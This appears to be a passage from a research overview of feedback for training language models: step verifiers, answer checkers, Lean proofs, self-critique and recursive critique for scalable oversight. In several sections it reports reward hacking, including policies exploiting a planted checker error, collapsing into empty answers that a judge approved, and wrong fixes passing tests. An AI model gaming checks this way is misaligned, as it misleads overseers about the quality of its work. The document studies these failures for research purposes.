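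A step's hard label can be a poor guide to whether the step is correct. Suppose a correct step belongs to a problem so hard that the model finishes it successfully only 10% of the time. All eight completions fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the step is then labelled "incorrect". A wrong step from which the model recovers 10% of the time has the same 57% chance of being labelled "correct" as the correct step. Drawing more completions would measure the 10% more precisely but would not separate the two steps. With 64 completions, both would almost always be labelled "correct".

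Zhang and colleagues' remedy is consensus filtering. A large language model also checks each solution step by step, and the developers keep the solution only if this judge and the sampled labels agree on where the first error is. They kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A verifier trained on these clearly beat one trained on all the sampled labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering helps because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. Sampled labels can be wrong when a completion reaches the right answer by luck, while the judge can misread a step. Filtering can't remove mistakes that both methods make, and it may discard many of the hardest problems.

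Using this filter on a larger dataset, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier that reached an F1 of 73.5, far above the 56.5 from training on human labels alone. The survey's request was therefore achievable for developers who had known answers and a strong judge. Better use of human labels also helped. In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier of the same size to write an analysis of each step before its yes-or-no verdict. They started from PRM800K and kept only machine-written analyses that agreed with the human labels. Their verifier reached an F1 of 70.4.

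Letting a verifier label its own training data takes less work. In September 2026, Gan, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* using pseudo-labels, which are a model's own confident predictions treated as true and require no sampled completions. Adding pseudo-labels to a fifth of PRM800K lowered best-of-n accuracy from 69.1% to 66.1%. But they helped in 11 of 12 comparisons using beam search, where the verifier repeatedly picks the most promising partial solutions to extend.

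Gan and colleagues' own method performed better on both tasks. It estimates the chance that each step breaks a sound argument or repairs a broken one, so the probability of a sound argument after a step is

P(sound after) = P(sound before) × (1 − P(break)) + P(unsound before) × P(repair)

If an argument has a 0.9 probability of being sound, and the next step has a 0.2 chance of breaking a sound argument and a 0.5 chance of repairing an unsound one, the new probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. Each estimate depends on the one before it, so a label on the final answer can help train the estimates for every earlier step. Training on outcome labels alone scored 74.2% on best-of-n, against 74.4% for the full method, but reduced F1 on ProcessBench from 65.8 to 56.2. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes to close this gap by having a verifier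 reason through whole solutions in writing and rewarding it only for correct verdicts on them. Checking each step carefully is expected to make the final verdict more accurate.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Research on trained verifiers continued, but many developers stopped using them as the main reward for mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an alternative from the Chinese company DeepSeek, some of whose researchers had worked on Math-Shepherd. The company's model R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without first training on worked solutions. A program checked its answers to mathematics problems against the known answers and ran its code on test cases. The model received one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

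DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization, with 16 responses to each question. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 responses were correct, the average reward would be 0.25. The correct responses' rewards would be 0.75 above that average and the others' 0.25 below it, and training would make the correct responses more likely. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

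DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether they judged outcomes or steps, because it had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning." Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek did use reward models to train the final R1 model for helpfulness and safety, which have no answer key, and its own language model labeled the helpfulness data. The company used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 training steps because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

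Cao and colleagues did not anticipate how important answer keys and running code would become. They treat answer keys mainly as a way to select solutions for fine-tuning, and they count running code as environment feedback. By their categories, much of the later progress in reasoning came from sources other than model feedback.

Step verifiers may still help when answer checking provides no signal. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using step verifiers as the primary reward, since a policy can exploit their errors, but uses them for these all-wrong groups. When Gan and colleagues tried this strategy, whether it helped depended on the verifier's quality. Ordinary training on checked answers reached an average of 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding a verifier trained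 only on the human labels lowered the average to 59.0%, and adding one trained with pseudo-labels lowered it to 61.8%. Their break-and-repair verifier raised it to 65.4%.

### When the checker is wrong

A program that compares answers can make mistakes too. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning and gave them to four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so a correct answer could fail because it ended with a period. Another checker allowed an error of 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the true answer was 10,000 or more.

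Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while language models used as verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong ones. In one comparison by Cai and colleagues, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

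Under the rule-based checker, correct answers earn an average reward of 0.896 and wrong ones earn 0. Under the language model, the averages are 0.838 and 0.336, so the difference falls from 0.896 to 0.502. If the verifiers' errors are random, the smaller difference mostly slows learning, because comparing responses within a group removes the reward that wrong answers earn on average. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions reduced a model's final accuracy on MATH problems only from 75.9% to 72.0%. However, a different model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

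Verifier errors are much more dangerous when a policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues planted such an error in an answer checker, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% as the policy learned to exploit it. When Li and colleagues trained a policy against an AI judge with no planted error, 5 of 10 runs still collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge approved. Measuring a verifier's error rate before training cannot rule this out, because the policy's responses change during training.

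*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found the same trade-off in mathematics. Model-based verifiers were more accurate on fixed sets of answers but easier to exploit in training, while rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers as the policy improved. The paper recommends using rules where they work well and combining them with a model elsewhere. Software tests can also miss bugs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a well-known software benchmark in which a deliberate search found fixes that were known to be incorrect but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks.

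### Formal proofs

None of these answer checkers examines the reasoning, but a program can check reasoning written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A wrong step that happens to lead to the right answer, which sampling might label "correct", makes the proof fail. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes more generally between process verifiers, which predict whether a step is right, and programs, which can check it.

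The remaining weakness is the translation of problems into code. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem. For example, a theorem about every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3 is vacuously true, whatever it claims, because no such number exists. In 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks of Lean problems and reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of which they confirmed by machine. Some statements were vacuously true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. A model trained on vacuous statements could earn full reward for valid but useless proofs, so someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should.

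## Can written critiques from AI be trusted as a training signal?

Many tasks, such as writing a summary or planning an experiment, have no answer key and no formal statement to prove, but a reviewer can still point out what is wrong with an attempt. In the third form of model feedback that Cao and colleagues describe, a language model is the reviewer. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The target model writes a response.
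2. A critic, which may be another model or the target model itself, describes the response's faults and often suggests changes.
3. The target model rewrites the response using the critique.
4. Developers fine-tune the target model on the rewritten responses, so that its first attempts become more like them.

The first stage of Constitutional AI worked this way, with written principles guiding the critiques.

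Cao and colleagues argue for written critiques because text carries more meaning than a number or a verdict. A score of 0.3 indicates that a summary is poor, while a critique can point out that the second sentence gives the wrong year. A model can also revise its work from a score alone, but they note that this is harder because the model has to infer the missing information.

The survey gives models that write critiques only two paragraphs and calls their use in alignment "still underexplored." Models were not reliable critics of their own work, and most studies had used critiques to improve individual outputs instead of using them directly in training. A detailed critique is also more useful than a score only if the details are right, because a wrong critique can lead the target model to change something that was correct. The survey does not discuss this drawback.

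### The debate over self-feedback

Self-feedback is attractive because it needs neither human reviewers nor a stronger model. It is also puzzling, because we might expect a model that can recognize a mistake to avoid making it.

Some studies in the survey find that models have knowledge they can use to judge an answer but not to write one. For example, a model may give an answer and then reject it when asked whether it is correct. Other researchers argue that judging is a by-product of following instructions, and in their experiments the two abilities improved together. If they are right, ordinary alignment training also produces better critics.

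The opposing studies suggest that this ability is partly an illusion. West and colleagues (2023) argue that models learn to reproduce expert-level work without the understanding needed to criticize it. Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that self-correction sometimes lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, because the models could not tell whether their reasoning was right. Cao and colleagues add that some reported successes may have depended on a stronger model or on access to the correct answers. That access makes the task much easier, because the system can stop revising as soon as its answer is right.

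These findings are compatible if models can recognize some kinds of mistakes and not others. What matters for training is the balance. As the survey points out, revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Revision fixes 10 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 6 of the 60 right ones, for a net gain of 4. In general, if p is the share of answers that were right at first, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils,

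change in accuracy = (1 − p)f − ps

In the example, revision fixes 25% of wrong answers (f) and spoils 10% of right ones (s), so it raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy p is below f/(f + s), or about 71%. A model that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 would fix 5 and spoil 8, lowering its accuracy by 3 points. More accurate models therefore need more careful critics. At 95% initial accuracy, a critic that fixes a quarter of the mistakes must spoil fewer than about 1.3% of the right answers for revision to raise accuracy.

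### Judging a critique by its correction

In 2024, Cao and colleagues could find no thorough analysis of when revision helps and when it hurts. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) provided some of the missing measurements in *RealCritic*. Bowen Yu worked on both the survey and *RealCritic*.

An earlier benchmark, CriticBench, counted a critique as good if it correctly judged whether the solution was right or wrong. Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the quality of the critiques, and found that 26% of all critiques had the right verdict but were of low quality. Their figures also imply that a correct verdict was not a sign of a good critique, since the verdict was right for 86% of the low-quality critiques and 79% of the high-quality ones.

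RealCritic instead has the critic write a corrected solution after its critique, and scores the critique only by whether the correction reaches the right answer. A model could score well by ignoring the original solution and solving the problem from scratch, so the team worded the prompt to discourage this and checked the outputs for it.

The researchers tested six models from 2024 on five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. When the models criticized and corrected their own answers, five of the six became less accurate, by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points on average. Only o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, improved, from 59.3% to 62.6%.

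This average combines very different results across tasks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, o1-mini gained 19.4 points. Out of every 100 answers, it corrected about 26 wrong ones and changed about 6 right ones to wrong. It gained 24.0 points on college mathematics, but lost 23.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 28.0 on the science part of another benchmark. The two large gains came on tasks where its first answers were much worse than the other models', and self-critique only brought it roughly level with them. Over the remaining six tasks, o1-mini lost 2.9 points on average. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models of that generation were good at criticizing themselves.

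Models did better when criticizing other models' solutions. Half of these solutions were already correct, and the critics' corrections were right 55–66% of the time on average. Gains were largest on the school science and grade-school mathematics questions, most of which the critics could answer without help. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the critics' skill at solving problems more than at finding faults.

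### Criticizing the critique

A critique can be hard to check too, especially when the work it assesses is beyond the checker's ability. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed critiquing the critique. Xinyu Lu and Yaojie Lu worked on both this paper and the survey. The team hypothesized that each level of critique is easier than the one below it, much as a manager can assess two conflicting reports without redoing the work behind them.

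The researchers recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees. Some answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. Others read two such answers, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. At the next level, people read two answers and two critiques, and so on. On 64 high-school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels.

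People at higher levels also had more work to draw on. A third-level critique uses two answers, two critiques, two second-level critiques and the critic's own effort, or seven contributions. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took about the same total effort.

| Level | One person's accuracy | Vote with equal total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 88.3% |
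| Critique of a critique | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Third-level critique | 93.8% | 93.8% |

A simple vote among seven people who had only answered the questions gives most of the improvement. Third-level critique still scores higher, but it beats a vote at the second level by less than two questions out of 64. On an English reading test, the only other task taken to the third level, the votes that took equal effort scored 57–63% and the third-level critique scored 67%.

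The method is meant to help people supervise models that outperform them, so the team repeated the experiment with answers and critiques written by two Qwen2.5 models. They chose mathematics and English questions that were difficult for the participants and left out any that a model always got right or always got wrong.

| Task and model | Model alone | Person alone | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person at third level |
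|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI output they were judging, by up to 8.6 points. This is encouraging for oversight, because the same people did worse than the model when working alone. But accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four settings, which contradicts the idea that each further level makes the task easier.

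When models did all the judging, their critiques mostly failed to improve on their first answers. Qwen2.5-14B made small, steady gains on hard mathematics questions, from 31.7% to 35.9% over three levels. Its critiques reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when exactly one of the two answers it compared was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. This suggests it could sometimes choose a correct answer but could almost never produce one when neither answer was right. These models are small by current standards, so the exact figures probably do not apply to newer ones.

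### Using critiques in training

Cao and colleagues wanted researchers to find ways of using critiques in training, and some of them, including Boxi Cao, contributed to *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024), published two months after the survey's first version. Zheng, Lou and colleagues trained a model to check solutions step by step, using critique data built automatically without human labels. The trained critic improved results on grade-school and competition mathematics, either by discarding solutions it judged invalid or by revising them repeatedly. Learning to criticize also made the model better at solving problems, which supports the view that the two abilities develop together.

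The RealCritic team used corrections to select training data in *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic* (2025). A model compares a solution with a reference solution, writes a critique and then corrects the solution. If the correction reaches the known answer, the critique goes into the model's training set. This filter requires problems with known answers, and it can accept a critique that contains a false statement but still leads to a correct result.

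Neither method gives the policy the full content of a critique as a reward. *Text2Grad* (2025) tries to do this by linking each comment to the words it concerns. If a critique praises a summary's opening but objects to a date, the words in the opening receive a positive reward and the date receives a negative one. The policy can then change the faulty part without becoming less likely to write the rest. The same reward model writes the critiques and predicts these local rewards.

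Generative reward models also combine the survey's categories. They write out their reasoning before giving a score or choosing the better response. The process verifier described earlier, which analyzes each step before giving a yes-or-no verdict, has a similar design. Reasoning first gives the judge a chance to check details, which can make its score or choice more accurate. In ordinary reinforcement learning, though, the policy learns only from that final score or choice and doesn't receive the written explanation of what went wrong.

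These models are usually trained on verdicts, and they can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. In their 2026 work on R-Align, Lai and colleagues describe two reward models that had nearly equal benchmark scores but produced very different policies. They measured how often a correct choice came with a rationale that conflicted with a reference explanation. Reward models with higher rates tended to produce policies that deteriorated during training. One likely reason is that a judge can pick the better response for a superficial feature, such as a confident tone, which the policy then learns to exploit. To address this, Lai and colleagues train the judge on the rationale as well as the verdict, which requires trustworthy reference explanations.

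### Judging alignment research

The survey ends by discussing models that could do alignment research and so improve their own safety. It mentions OpenAI's Superalignment plan, announced in 2023, in which people would put less effort into producing research proposals and more into evaluating them. Good evaluation is therefore crucial, and two studies from August 2026 show how much it matters whether the results can be measured.

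Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of reducing ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, received scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. For each benchmark, the system calculated how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

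share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then took the geometric mean of the shares. If a method closed 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another, the geometric mean would be √(0.5 × 0.08), or 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 29%. A method with no gain on one of the benchmarks scored zero. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden, had another copy of Claude inspect the code for cheating, and rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability.

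The best methods reduced all ten failures, both on the hidden benchmarks and in larger models. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison between human researchers and agents as a direct contest, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck as well as skill. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to their results. The choice of benchmarks mattered more, since methods developed on only one benchmark did not generalize. The agents needed good measurements more than good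 initial ideas, and people had chosen the failures and set up the tests.

Much alignment research has no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research proposals before anyone has carried them out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the ratings differed by at least two points. Another researcher would pick the higher-rated proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

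The test is too small to rank the models precisely, because each score has a margin of about ten points either way. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When two proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement also questioned the comparison to people, doubting that the participants had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The labels record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody ran the projects to find out whether the researchers were right.

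Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but their judgments were about as accurate as chance. Baig and colleagues still think future models could catch up with the human researchers.

Until they do, weak judgment is a problem for plans to gradually hand alignment research over to AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which agents build the safety case, or evidence-based argument for safety, for each new generation of AI and take over more of the research as they improve. It argues that the safety case could be "catastrophically misleading" even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. Honest mistakes could make it so if neither the human reviewers nor the AI critics can recognize them.
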